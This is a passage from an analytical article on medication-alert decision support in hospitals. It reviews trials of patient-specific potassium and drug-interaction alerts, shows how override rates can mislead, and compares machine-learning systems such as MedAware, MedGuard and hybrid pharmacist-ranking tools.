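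Trees also deal poorly with many moderate risks that add up. The citalopram tree considers eight patient factors, including age, sex, heart failure and sepsis. Eight yes-or-no questions have 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of answers, too many for experts to judge one by one. A point score avoids this by giving each factor a number and adding the numbers up. Malone's team applied one such score, the Tisdale score, to 1,698 patients with at least two QT measurements. Patients with high scores had about four times the odds of death of those with low scores (odds ratio 4.27, 95% confidence interval 1.74 to 10.45). Some of that difference probably reflects how ill the patients were, since sepsis and heart failure are dangerous whatever drugs a patient takes. Setting a score's points and cutoff with confidence therefore requires data on the harm that the drugs themselves cause.

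Finally, a tree attached to an existing alert cannot find a problem that never triggered one. The Erlangen pharmacists made 244 interventions during the study, and 158 of them (64.8%) did not come from the software's alerts. Half of those concerned the choice or absence of a drug, most often because a patient had no prescription for a condition that needed treatment.

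## Whether patient-specific alerts change prescribing and prevent harm

Removing irrelevant alerts saves prescribers time, but it doesn't necessarily make them act on the remaining alerts. Acting on an alert protects a patient only if the order would otherwise have caused harm.

The decision tree removes the invented patient's potassium alert, but the prescriber would have overridden it anyway, so the treatment is the same. If the potassium were high and the alert appeared, canceling the order would count as heeding the alert. But the alert would have prevented an injury only if nobody would have caught the problem without it. The prescriber might have seen the result anyway, or a pharmacist might have stopped the order.

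Researchers can look for fewer alerts, more alerts heeded or fewer patients harmed. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review of studies in primary and long-term care, separates process measures, such as alert and response rates, from measures of harm, such as injuries and deaths. It lists only five studies with harm as the main outcome.

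### How override rates fall when prescribing stays the same

Suppose a hospital displays 1,000 alerts and prescribers heed 60 of them, an override rate of 94%. The hospital then removes alerts that prescribers always override, and they go on heeding the same 60:

| Alerts removed | Alerts left | Heeded | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 94% |
| 400 | 600 | 60 | 540 | 90% |
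| 800 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 70% |
| 887 | 113 | 60 | 53 | 47% |

If *n* is the original number of alerts, *h* the number heeded and *k* the number removed, then

override rate = 1 − *h* / (*n* − *k*)

The rate falls as *k* rises, even though every patient gets the same drugs in all four rows. The number of heeded alerts per 100 orders is a better measure, because removing ignored alerts can't raise it. In the crossover study of pharmacy staff, a similar measure, interventions per 1,000 orders, more than doubled.

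The Brussels potassium alerts provide weaker evidence of changed prescribing. Acceptance rose from 5.7% to 86.5% after the hospital hid 92.8% of the alerts. Out of 1,000 old alerts, prescribers would have accepted 57, and the new system would have displayed 72. If those 72 included all 57, acceptance would have reached 79% with no change in prescribers' behavior. Hiding alerts could therefore explain most of the increase, and the broader definition of acceptance could explain the rest.

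*Optimizing Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Using a Multidimensional Approach* (Daniels, Burlison and colleagues, 2019) describes 26 changes at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis that affected 47% of interaction alerts. Potassium was a major target. It accounted for about 20% of all alerts over three years, although staff already monitored potassium regularly (St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients*, 2019). The hospital replaced the vendor's potassium alert with one that appears only if the patient's level is high. Overall, interruptive interaction alerts fell from 22.9 to 14 per 100 orders, and for attending physicians they fell from 6.5 to 1.2.

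Chou and colleagues report that the override rate at St. Jude fell from 93.9% to 46.8%, but this doesn't fit the other numbers. At the old rate, clinicians heeded about 1.4 alerts per 100 orders. If they overrode 46.8% of the later 14 alerts per 100 orders, they would have heeded 7.4, more than five times as many, and the number of overrides would have dropped by 70%. The hospital reports that overrides dropped by 40%, about the same as the drop in alerts, which would leave the override rate at about 92%.

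Removing ignored alerts can't explain the 46.8% either. With 1.4 heeded alerts per 100 orders, cutting the total to 14 would lower the override rate only to 90%. The 46.8% is probably the share of alerts that the hospital changed, mistaken for an override rate. Chou and colleagues say that the hospital made 30.2% of its alerts more contextual and suppressed another 16.5%, which adds up to 46.7%.

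The St. Jude project is still good evidence that a hospital can cut alerts substantially. Daniels and colleagues report two patient safety events related to the changes, so suppressing alerts carries some risk. The project provides little evidence that clinicians heeded more of the remaining alerts.

### Showing laboratory values inside the alert

Duke, Li and Dexter (2013) ran a six-month randomized trial with 1,029 outpatient physicians. All received alerts when prescribing drug combinations that can raise potassium. For half of the physicians, the intervention group, the alert also displayed the patient's latest potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The researchers defined high-risk patients as those with a potassium above 5.0 mmol/L, a creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, or both.

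| | Adherence with laboratory values | Adherence without them | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 15.3% | 16.8% | 0.71 |
| Other patients | 14.6% | 18.6% | below 0.01 |

Physicians who could see the laboratory values were no more likely to heed alerts for high-risk patients. They also heeded these alerts about as often as alerts for other patients.

The lower adherence for other patients may be an improvement. A normal potassium level is a good reason to continue with the order, so some physicians probably read the values and found them reassuring. If so, normal values made physicians more willing to prescribe, but abnormal values did not make them more cautious.

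In *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (Pharmacy Times, 2013), Horn and Hansten, two pharmacy professors who later worked on the Arizona decision trees, comment on the trial. They highlight a small chart review of patients who received the combination despite the alert. Of the 10 patients with the highest starting potassium, 4 developed hyperkalemia, and 2 of those needed hospital treatment. None of the 10 with the lowest starting potassium developed it. Twenty charts are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that the laboratory values identified patients in danger and that physicians didn't act on them.

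Horn and Hansten also note that the trial counted only whether the patient received both drugs. A physician who lowered the dose or ordered an early blood test would have counted as ignoring the alert, even though either response could be right. The low adherence figures therefore overstate how often physicians did nothing.

Another limitation is that the trial added context to the alerts but did not use it to decide which alerts to show, so physicians received as many as before. Those who habitually closed alerts without reading them would never have seen the potassium value. The result is strong evidence against simply adding laboratory values to an existing alert, but it provides little evidence for or against an alert that appears only when the potassium is high.

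### The Zurich trial of selective potassium notices

Beeler, Eschmann and colleagues (2019), in *Negligible impact of highly patient-specific decision support for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions*, tested patient-specific filtering of alerts. They randomized 29 clinical units at University Hospital Zurich for a year. Staff in 14 units saw potassium notices, while in the other 15 the software determined when a notice was due but didn't display it. The hospital had no other automatic interaction alerts, so staff in the control units saw none. The trial covered 34,253 hospital stays and 4,861 potassium-raising interactions that the hospital's database rated as serious.

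The software checked each patient throughout the time they took the interacting drugs, and could show three kinds of notice:

- a reminder to measure potassium, if the last result was more than 48 hours old and nobody had planned another test
- a warning, if potassium was 4.9 mmol/L or higher
- an alert, if it was 5.5 or higher

Each notice appeared as a red bar at the top of the patient's record and disappeared once the condition no longer applied. Clicking it opened a window with the patient's results and some suggested actions, which a physician could start with one more click. The intervention units had 2,804 interactions, for which the software displayed 869 reminders, 356 warnings and 62 alerts.

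| | Notices displayed | Notices hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps of more than 72 hours between potassium tests | 4.66% (451 of 9,686) | 4.06% (249 of 6,140) |
| Average time between tests | 22.9 hours | 23.7 hours |
| Interactions during which potassium reached 5.5 | 1.78% (50 of 2,804) | 1.31% (27 of 2,057) |
| Interactions ordered when the patient already had hyperkalemia | 0.25% (7) | 0.49% (10) |

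The main outcome, long gaps between tests, did not improve. The only significant benefit was that the average time between tests fell by 48 minutes, which Beeler and colleagues consider of very limited clinical significance.

Without a control group, physicians' responses could easily have made the reminders look much more effective. After 93% of the reminders, physicians ordered or planned a potassium test, or stopped or planned to stop one of the drugs. But staff in the control units did much the same without seeing any reminder. In the records, a test order followed 52.0% of reminders in the intervention units, and the drug combination ended after 45.0%. In the control units, where the reminders were hidden, the figures were 49.3% and 47.6%.

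Beeler and colleagues list several weaknesses in the design. None of the notices interrupted the physician, even when the patient had hyperkalemia, and some may have appeared shortly after the physician had made the decision. A forceful alert at the moment of ordering might have done better. Horn and Hansten similarly suggest requiring a justification when the patient's potassium is already high.

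Forceful alerts have risks of their own. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of a nearly hard stop against combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The trial ended early because some patients got the needed antibiotic late and others had their warfarin stopped by mistake. Bell and colleagues also found that all four studies of alerts requiring no response reported better prescribing. Although none was randomized, these studies provide some evidence that alerts can work without interrupting the prescriber.

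Good existing care is probably the main reason for the Zurich result. Staff in the control units already tested potassium about once a day, and potassium reached 5.5 during only about one interaction in 76. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in long gaps between tests from 6% to 5%, but the control units were already at 4%. The same notices might help more in a clinic where patients go months without a blood test.

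The two groups also differed, despite the randomization. Patients in the intervention units averaged 32.3 medication orders, compared with 22.6 in the control units, and had lower starting potassium. The kidney and heart departments were both in the control group. In a simple calculation from the counts, the risk of hyperkalemia with notices was 1.36 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 2.16). Taken at face value, this makes a large benefit unlikely, but the interval would be wider if it accounted for the differences between units.

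### Alerts tailored to Dutch intensive care units

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units had a better result. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) described its design in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, and *The Lancet* published the results in 2024. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, so all units began as controls and switched to the intervention one after another in random order. After the switch, physicians saw alerts only for interactions considered high-risk in intensive care. In an earlier survey by Bakker's team, experts had judged 38% of 148 interactions not clinically relevant in that setting.

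The analysis included 9,887 patients. Before the switch, patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 26.2 afterward, a difference of 26%. Because different units and patients contributed to the two periods, the better estimate is the difference after adjusting for units and patients' characteristics, which was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

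This is the best evidence that more selective alerts can change which drugs patients receive. The outcome was the drugs that staff administered, so it could not have improved merely because ignored alerts were no longer counted.

The study is weaker evidence for using individual patient data, because the researchers tailored the alerts to the intensive care setting by choosing which drug pairs should trigger a warning. Malone's project had planned to test decision trees for individual patients in live use, but largely could not.

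The result is also harder to interpret because the units did not all start with the same alerts. Five of the nine already had interaction alerts, so in those units the trial mainly replaced a broad set with a narrower one. The other four received interaction alerts for the first time. The 12% combines both effects. If most of it came from these four units, the trial would show the value of having alerts rather than of filtering them.

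*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, adds that intensive care stays became shorter and that staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations. Better monitoring is a plausible benefit, since physicians sometimes have good reason to give a risky combination. The shorter stays are harder to attribute to the alerts, because they depend on many things besides drug interactions.

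### Injuries and deaths

Bell and colleagues summarize the wider evidence more optimistically. They reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds, including dose and allergy checks, and 58 reported better prescribing. Eleven of the studies measured patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage.

Those counts probably overstate the benefit. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies but in only 8 of the 13 randomized trials. Only 12 of the non-randomized studies accounted for seasonal changes, and only 2 of the randomized trials clearly concealed the group assignments in advance. Counting studies also gives a small before-and-after comparison the same weight as a large trial. None of the 13 trials tested alerts that don't interrupt, so the count does not include the negative result from Zurich.

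Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, asked a narrower question. They searched for studies published from 1990 to the end of 2024 that compared interaction alerts with similar care without them. They found only eight, seven of them randomized trials, with 43,413 patients in total. The pooled results were:

| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts | 95% confidence interval |
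|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Adverse drug interactions that the alerts targeted | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

The alerts seem to have changed some prescribing, though the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Holbrook and colleagues found no significant improvement in outcomes that matter to patients. They recommend making alerts more accurate and more specific to the patient, but the Zurich notices were highly specific and still produced no measurable benefit.

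The odds ratio for death is probably not cause for alarm, although mortality was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without. These percentages match the Zurich trial, where 22 patients died in the intervention units and 14 in the control units, so that trial probably supplied most of the data. None of these deaths was related to hyperkalemia, and Beeler and colleagues did not adjust the comparison for how ill the patients were.

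The result for adverse interactions is compatible with anything from a 44% fall in the odds to a 34% rise, so it can't establish that alerts fail to prevent harm. Settling the question would require a much larger trial. At the Zurich control rate of 1.31%, it would need more than 16,000 interactions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in hyperkalemia, even before allowing for differences between units. Detecting a reduction in the heart rhythm disturbances that hyperkalemia can cause would require even more interactions, because most patients with high potassium never have one.

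## Systems that learn from prescribing records and past responses

The alerts in these trials all came from hand-written rules. Developers of learned systems have mostly used three designs, which differ chiefly in the training target, meaning what the model learns to predict:

| | Outlier detection | Override prediction | Hybrid ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The order and the patient's record | The alert, the user and the patient's record | The order, the patient's record and hand-written rules |
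| Training target | What prescribers usually order for similar patients | Whether the user overrode the alert | Whether a pharmacist intervened |
| Output | An alert if the order is improbable | A hidden alert if an override is likely | A list of orders or patients for a pharmacist, riskiest first |
| Characteristic error | Flags rare but correct treatment and misses common mistakes | Hides warnings that prescribers wrongly ignore | Misses problems that pharmacists tend to miss |

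### Flagging drugs that are unusual for the patient

Outlier detection starts with a model of ordinary prescribing. As *Better medicine through machine learning* explains, the model uses historical data to estimate how likely an event is in a given context, and the software flags a new event if its probability is very small. For a drug order, the condition is

P(drug | age, sex, diagnoses, laboratory values, other drugs) < θ

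where θ is a threshold that the vendor or hospital chooses.

Suppose θ is 1% and the hospital's records contain 1,000 patients similar to the invented patient, with a potassium near 3.1. If 400 of them received potassium chloride, the probability is 40% and no alert appears. If only 2 of 1,000 similar patients with a potassium near 5.9 received it, the probability is 0.2% and the software flags the order. These made-up numbers show how a model could reproduce the main branch of the potassium tree without anyone writing it.

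The same model also covers drugs and combinations that no editor has considered. MedAware's *3 Dangerous Medication Errors Missed by Legacy CDS Tools*, a vendor's article, mainly argues that some dangerous mistakes are so rare that nobody could practically write a rule for each one.

A model's results depend on which facts it uses. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* describes a method that used only the dose and daily frequency. It outperformed typical outlier detection methods, but without age or weight it could not recognize an adult dose as unusual for a small child. Its developers later launched NoHarm.ai, a service that screens hospital prescriptions.

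A drug can also have a low probability just because there are many good alternatives. If doctors choose among dozens of similar drugs for a condition, one of them might account for only 0.5% of prescriptions. With a threshold of 1%, the software would flag it every time. One remedy is to compare the probability with the drug's overall frequency:

P(drug | patient) / P(drug)

If the drug makes up 0.05% of all orders, it is ten times as common among orders for patients with this condition, which suggests that doctors prescribe it to them deliberately.

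### MedAware in Boston and Israel

MedAware, an Israeli company, was probably the first to sell a machine learning system for preventing prescribing errors. Gordon Schiff and colleagues (2017) ran its software on the old records of 747,985 patients from two academic medical centers in Boston. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a review by Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), reports that reviewers compared 126 alerts with the patients' charts and judged 96 (76.2%) clinically valid. They rated three-quarters of these as having medium or high clinical value.

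A second Boston evaluation, *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), used outpatient data from 2009 to 2013. MedAware generated 10,668 alerts, and the existing decision support would not have raised 68.2% of them. In a random sample of 300 alerts, 92% were accurate according to the coded data and 79.7% were clinically valid. TechTarget's *Machine Learning System Accurately Identifies Medication Errors* reports that reviewers rated half of the 300 as having medium or high value.

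This is good evidence that outlier detection finds plausible problems that rules miss. But no prescriber saw these alerts, so the estimated savings of just over $60 per alert depend on how prescribers would have responded. The reviewers also examined only orders that the software had flagged, so their findings give its positive predictive value but not its sensitivity.

Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in research on outlier systems generally. In *Machine learning for medication error detection*, they reviewed 22 studies, and those that used unsupervised methods, which need no labeled examples of errors, did not systematically measure sensitivity.

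Hogue and colleagues (2021) tested an outlier model at a Canadian mother-and-child hospital. Graafsma and colleagues report that the model detected only 26% of atypical orders, with a positive predictive value of 35%. It did better when it assessed all of a patient's drugs together, detecting 75% of atypical combinations with a positive predictive value of 49%.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel put MedAware into live use. Segal and colleagues (2019) ran it silently for several months, then showed its alerts to physicians in one internal medicine department. The study covered 78,017 orders between July 2016 and April 2018. Its results, with the last row calculated from the others, were:

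| | Older rule-based system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 orders | 371 | 4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 16% | 85% |
| Alerts that led to a change | 5.3% | 43% |
| Changes per 1,000 orders | 20 | 1.7 |

Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues (2026) write in *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* that MedAware caused over eight times as many prescribing changes as the older system. One of these authors works at Sheba. The eightfold difference is per alert, but the older system produced about 93 times as many alerts, so it led to more than ten times as many changes in total if the published percentages are right. MedAware's total is fairly certain, since *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports 135 changed or discontinued prescriptions, or 1.7 per 1,000 orders.

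Some of the changes after the older alerts might have happened anyway, as the control units in the Zurich trial showed. Still, the comparison supports adding MedAware to the rules rather than replacing them, because the extra alerts are few and usually relevant. About 60% of the extra alerts also came from monitoring patients after the order, which the older system did not do.

### MedGuard and missing diagnoses

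MedGuard, from AESOP Technology in Taipei, checks whether each drug on an outpatient prescription fits a recorded diagnosis. Its developers analyzed 1.3 billion prescriptions in Taiwan's national health insurance database to find diagnoses and drugs that go together, and built a list of acceptable pairs. If nothing on the prescription justifies a drug, the software flags it and suggests diagnoses that would fit. For example, it flags azathioprine, an immunosuppressant, for a patient whose only diagnoses are diabetes, a severe soft-tissue infection and insomnia.

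Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, followed 44 physicians at a Taiwanese hospital through 2023. MedGuard flagged 10,006 of their 438,558 prescriptions (2.28%), and the physicians accepted at least one suggestion for 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions. Two of the seven authors are significant shareholders in AESOP.

When physicians accept a MedGuard alert, they often add a diagnosis and leave the drug unchanged. For example, all 92 accepted suggestions for the blood pressure drug amlodipine added a diagnosis of hypertension. The drug was presumably correct and the record incomplete. In an earlier two-year study of MedGuard, physicians accepted 48.88% of alerts but changed the prescription for only 28.08% of those, or about 14% of all alerts.

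More complete records are useful because other checks depend on the diagnoses. But if a physician picks the wrong drug from a list, the software offers a diagnosis that would justify the mistake, and the physician can accept it with one click.

The acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% during the year. Liu and colleagues suggest that physicians learned to avoid the obvious omissions, which left only the harder cases. Physicians may also have paid less attention over time, or those who joined later may have differed from early adopters. The study had no control group to separate these explanations.

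Acceptance also varied by specialty, from 96.59% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology. Rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomach from steroids, and MedGuard suggested adding a diagnosis of reflux or ulcers that the patient didn't have. Preventive use caused a similar problem with aspirin, the most frequently flagged drug, and physicians accepted only 171 of the 568 suggestions about it.

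### Why unusual is not the same as dangerous

MedGuard treats omeprazole with a steroid as unusual only because the reason for it isn't among the coded diagnoses. Other orders really are unusual, because a patient with a rare disease needs drugs that few patients take, and a patient for whom the standard treatments have failed may need a combination the hospital has never used. Orders for new treatments are also unusual until the records contain enough examples.

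In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht and colleagues (2013) acknowledged that alerts about statistically unusual actions are not always helpful, but hypothesized that such actions would be errors often enough to justify the method.

Whether they do depends on how many harmful and harmless orders the system flags. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 orders were harmful. If an outlier detector flagged 10 of the harmful orders and 50 of the harmless ones, its positive predictive value would be 10 out of 60, or 17%, compared with 1.9% for the rule-based check. But it would miss 10 harmful orders, while the rule-based check missed one.

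The formula for outlier detection also does not account for severity. An unexplained vitamin tablet and a tenfold overdose could have the same probability. A vendor can add severity ratings, but people have to write them or a model has to learn them from other data.

Common errors are a deeper problem because the model learns them as normal practice. The newer oral anticoagulants prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the correct dose depends on factors such as age, weight and kidney function. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 24% of these patients, and 32% of those in Asia, received a dose outside the approved labeling. Doses below the labeled amount are associated with more strokes and no fewer major bleeds.

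Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients with a certain age, weight and kidney function receive a dose that is too low. The model gives that dose a probability of 0.3, so it would not flag the dose at a threshold of 1%. More data from the same hospital would only make this estimate more precise. A rule taken from the drug's labeling would catch the error the first time.

The Nebraska surgical patients are another example. Before the hospital limited its penicillin warning, 65.3% of the reviewed patients with a recorded penicillin allergy received vancomycin. A model trained on those records would treat vancomycin as the usual choice for the invented patient. The warning had probably encouraged doctors to prescribe it, so the model would reproduce the effects of a bad rule.

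### Predicting which alerts prescribers will override

Override prediction leaves the existing rules in place and filters their alerts. For each past alert, the training data contain facts about the drug, the patient and the user, along with the user's response. The model estimates the probability that the user will override a new alert, and the software hides the alert if this probability is above a cutoff.

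The largest test is by Siru Liu and colleagues (2022), in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. They used 3.48 million medication alerts from one year at a US university medical center, involving 8,270 providers. For each of five types of model, they set the cutoff so that the filter would keep at least 99% of the alerts that users had heeded. The best model, which combined many small decision trees, hid 54% of alerts, while the weakest hid 14%. These figures come from Graafsma and colleagues, who list the model as not in use.

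After filtering, users would have heeded 19% of the remaining alerts, which implies that they heeded about 88 of every 1,000 original alerts. The filter would hide 540 of those 1,000 and leave 460, including about 87 that users heeded. The override rate would fall from 91% to 81%, but prescribing would barely change.

A high score on this task therefore shows that the model can imitate prescribers, whose decisions may be wrong. In the study by Edrees and colleagues, prescribers overrode 87.3% of the highest-severity alerts, and reviewers judged 45.4% of all the sampled overrides appropriate. If these rates applied to 1,000 alerts, a perfect predictor would hide 873 of them. Reviewers would judge about 396 of those overrides appropriate and think prescribers should have heeded the other 477 alerts, yet the predictor would score perfectly on the usual measures of accuracy.

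In general, if *o* is the override rate and *a* is the share of overrides that are appropriate, the number wrongly hidden per 1,000 alerts is

1,000 × *o* × (1 − *a*)

The 477 is only an illustration, because the 87.3% and the 45.4% describe different groups of alerts. Matching the figures properly gives a wide range:

| Alerts | Overridden per 1,000 | Appropriate overrides | Wrongly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
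| The two published figures combined | 873 | 45.4% | 477 |
| All high-priority alerts, weighted by their true numbers | 957 | about 68% | about 306 |
| Highest-severity alerts only | 873 | 0.5% | 869 |

Override prediction is most harmful for the most severe alerts, where almost every override was inappropriate. A hospital could use it to filter only the other alerts.

Hiding an alert that the prescriber would have overridden anyway is reasonable if the alert would have had no other effect, because hiding it saves time and leaves the patient no worse off. But prescribers often override an alert while planning to monitor the patient or take precautions. If the alert prompted any of those precautions, hiding it would remove them.

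Hiding alerts also makes the mistake harder to correct. Once an alert stops appearing, nobody can respond to it, so the hospital collects no evidence that the model was wrong. The hospital also has less reason to redesign a hidden alert, even though a better design might have persuaded prescribers. And if the model uses each prescriber's past behavior, it will show the fewest warnings to the prescribers who dismiss them most carelessly.

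### Combining a trained model with rules

Hybrid systems usually advise pharmacists, who already review orders and need to decide which ones to examine closely. Corny and colleagues (2020) tested Lumio Medication, a hybrid system from the Paris company Lumio Medical, at a 592-bed French hospital. They trained it on data from 94,720 hospital stays and tested it on 3,364 orders for 412 other patients. Graafsma and colleagues give the results alongside those of a conventional system:

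| | Conventional system | Lumio Medication |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69% | 74% |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 74% |

Lumio caught slightly more of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention and raised far fewer false alarms. It missed 26% of the orders that needed intervention, although none of the missed problems was life-threatening. With 412 patients, the study was too small to show that life-threatening misses are rare.

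A South Korean hospital adopted a hybrid system for children's outpatient prescriptions. Lee and colleagues (2022) report that it reduced monthly alerts from 1,613 to 158, with a positive predictive value of 73% and a sensitivity of 81%, meaning that it missed about one error in five.

Jeong and colleagues built a hybrid for anticoagulants at another South Korean hospital and tested it at two more. It has 44 rules about the patient, 1,129 rules about drug interactions, and a model trained on 75,200 prescriptions from 2020 to predict whether a pharmacist would intervene. The software combines them into one score:

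risk = 1 if any rule applies, and otherwise the model's probability

Every hour it retrieves new prescriptions and displays the flagged ones on a dashboard for pharmacists. To test it, at least two pharmacists reviewed every anticoagulant prescription on the chosen days:

| | Prescriptions | Alerts | Needed intervention | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (development site) | 466 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
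| Hospital B | 966 | 310 | 82 | 0 |
| Hospital C, September 2024 | 417 | 117 | 22 | 0 |
| Hospital C, December 2024 | 31 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Missing none of 120 problems is impressive, particularly since the researchers did not retrain the model for the other hospitals. The result is more convincing for hospital B, where the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 95.6%, than for hospital A, where it starts at 73.5%. Jeong and colleagues do not report hiding the alerts from the reviewers, so the reviewers may have examined flagged prescriptions more closely.

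Under the scoring formula, the trained model can add alerts to those from the rules but can't remove any. Every rule-based alert gets the maximum score, so a minor interaction ranks above an order to which the model gives a 90% probability of needing intervention. Interactions caused between 29% and 48% of the alerts, and few of those alerts led to an intervention. Letting the model rank the rule-based alerts as well might save more of the pharmacists' time.

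It is also unclear how much the model contributed. Based on the published counts, it was the only source of 21 alerts at hospital A, 111 at hospital B and 9 at hospital C. Jeong and colleagues don't report how many of these needed intervention. They attribute the large number at one outside hospital to missing laboratory results. Missing results can be a useful warning that nobody is monitoring the patient, but they can also reflect a gap in the data.

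Studies of such models usually emphasize the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model scores a random order with a problem higher than a random order without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jeong and colleagues report values from 0.871 to 0.963. When problems are rare, a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts. Hêche and colleagues list a Japanese model that predicts corrections to doses of the steroid prednisolone, with an AUROC of 0.92 and a sensitivity of 95%. Its positive predictive value was 1.3%, which means about one alert in 77 was correct.

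The threshold for flagging an order can make similar models look very different. Balestra and colleagues (2021), at a US medical center, predicted which orders would need a pharmacist's intervention. Their model caught 99% of these orders, but only 9% of the orders it flagged needed intervention. A similar 2025 model from Strasbourg caught only 46%, but its published scores imply that roughly 80% of its flags were correct. The US threshold suits a hospital with enough pharmacists to check most orders, and the French one suits a hospital that can check only a few.

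Ranking partly avoids this choice, because pharmacists can start at the top of the list and work down until they run out of time. *A machine learning-based clinical predictive tool* (Abdo, Gallay and colleagues, 2024) describes a system developed in Reims, France, that ranks patients rather than orders. It identifies newly admitted patients at high risk of medication errors so pharmacists can see them first for medication reconciliation, which compares the hospital's orders with what the patient takes at home.

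### Choosing a better training target

A model that predicts overrides has plenty of data but the wrong goal. Better targets cost more, and each has its own bias:

| Target | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers' responses to alerts | Almost none | Counts careless overrides as correct |
| Orders that prescribers cancel themselves | Low | Includes only the mistakes that they notice |
| Pharmacists' interventions | Low if they already record them | Omits what they overlook and reflects local habits |
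| Expert review | High | Depends on the reviewers' criteria and what the chart contains |
| Later harm | High and slow | Mixes the drug's effects with the illness and omits harm that staff prevented |

Canceled orders can be used to train a model to detect medication errors, because a cancellation often means the prescriber noticed a mistake. According to a US study that trained a model on them, only about 70% of canceled orders are true medication errors. Training on the rest leads the model to flag orders that had nothing wrong with them.

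Pharmacists' interventions are probably the best source of training data at scale, but they miss many errors. In the records that Jeong and colleagues used for training, pharmacists had intervened on 812 of 75,200 prescriptions (1.1%). When pharmacists at the same hospital later reviewed every prescription on two days, they found problems in 2.6%. At that rate, the 2020 training records would have contained about 1,940 problems, fewer than half of them labeled. The model would have learned to treat the other 1,100 or so as acceptable. This estimate is rough because the later rate is based on only 12 problems and prescribing may have changed.

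Standards also vary between hospitals. The same kind of review found problems in 8.5% of prescriptions at hospital B, more than three times the rate at hospital A. Jeong and colleagues think this reflects differences in both prescribing and how pharmacists define a problem. A model trained at one hospital will therefore learn that hospital's standard for when to call the prescriber.

Expert review can find problems that nobody noticed during treatment, but it takes so long that researchers get few examples. Jeong and colleagues limited each test period to between one and five days because two pharmacists had to review every prescription. Hêche and colleagues found that studies using expert labels generally had smaller datasets. One such study, in Taiyuan, China, had 3,047 examples, while the Strasbourg study, which took its labels from routine pharmacist review, had more than two million.

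Later harm to patients is the most relevant outcome for a model to learn from, but there are seldom enough cases to train one. In the year-long Zurich trial, potassium reached 5.5 mmol/L during only 77 interactions, and failing kidneys rather than the drugs may have caused some of those cases.

Good care distorts this target further. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient's potassium is rising and a doctor stops the supplement in time. The record shows a dangerous combination followed by no injury, so the model learns that the combination was safe. This distortion is greater in hospitals that prevent the harm more reliably.

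A sensible compromise is to train on pharmacists' interventions and have experts review a random sample of orders, including orders that no system flagged. Hêche and colleagues also recommend training methods that tolerate wrong labels. These methods work best when the errors are random. If pharmacists consistently overlook a problem, the data contain no correctly labeled examples of it, and someone has to write a rule or review charts to supply them.

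### Use and testing at other hospitals

Few learned systems had reached routine use by 2023. Graafsma and colleagues searched the literature in May of that year and found 10 studies of artificial intelligence for improving hospital medication alerts. Only two of the systems were in use, MedAware at Sheba and the children's system in South Korea. None of the studies tested its model at an outside hospital. The models' positive predictive values ranged from 9% to 100%, but the studies' targets differed too much for us to learn much about the technology from that range.

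Researchers had tried at least once before to move a model between countries. In *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model*, Chin, Song and colleagues (2021) ran a preliminary test of a medication-error model in general internal medicine clinics. According to Hêche and colleagues, the study took place in Boston and relied mainly on expert review rather than a labeled test set.

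The evidence has improved since then. MedGuard's year of use in Taiwan covered far more prescriptions than the Sheba study, and the South Korean anticoagulant system has passed a short test at two outside hospitals. Bonesteel and colleagues describe MedAware as still in use at Sheba. But Hêche and colleagues found that more than half of the 22 studies they reviewed were each done at a single center, and that testing at other hospitals remained rare.

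There is even less evidence that these systems improve outcomes. Neither the MedGuard study nor the South Korean one measured injuries to patients. Hêche and colleagues report that deploying the Taiyuan model, which identifies inappropriate prescriptions around orthopedic surgery, reduced costs and shortened hospital stays. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital and one group of patients, and a shorter stay does not show that fewer patients were harmed by their drugs.

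## What language models add and where they fail

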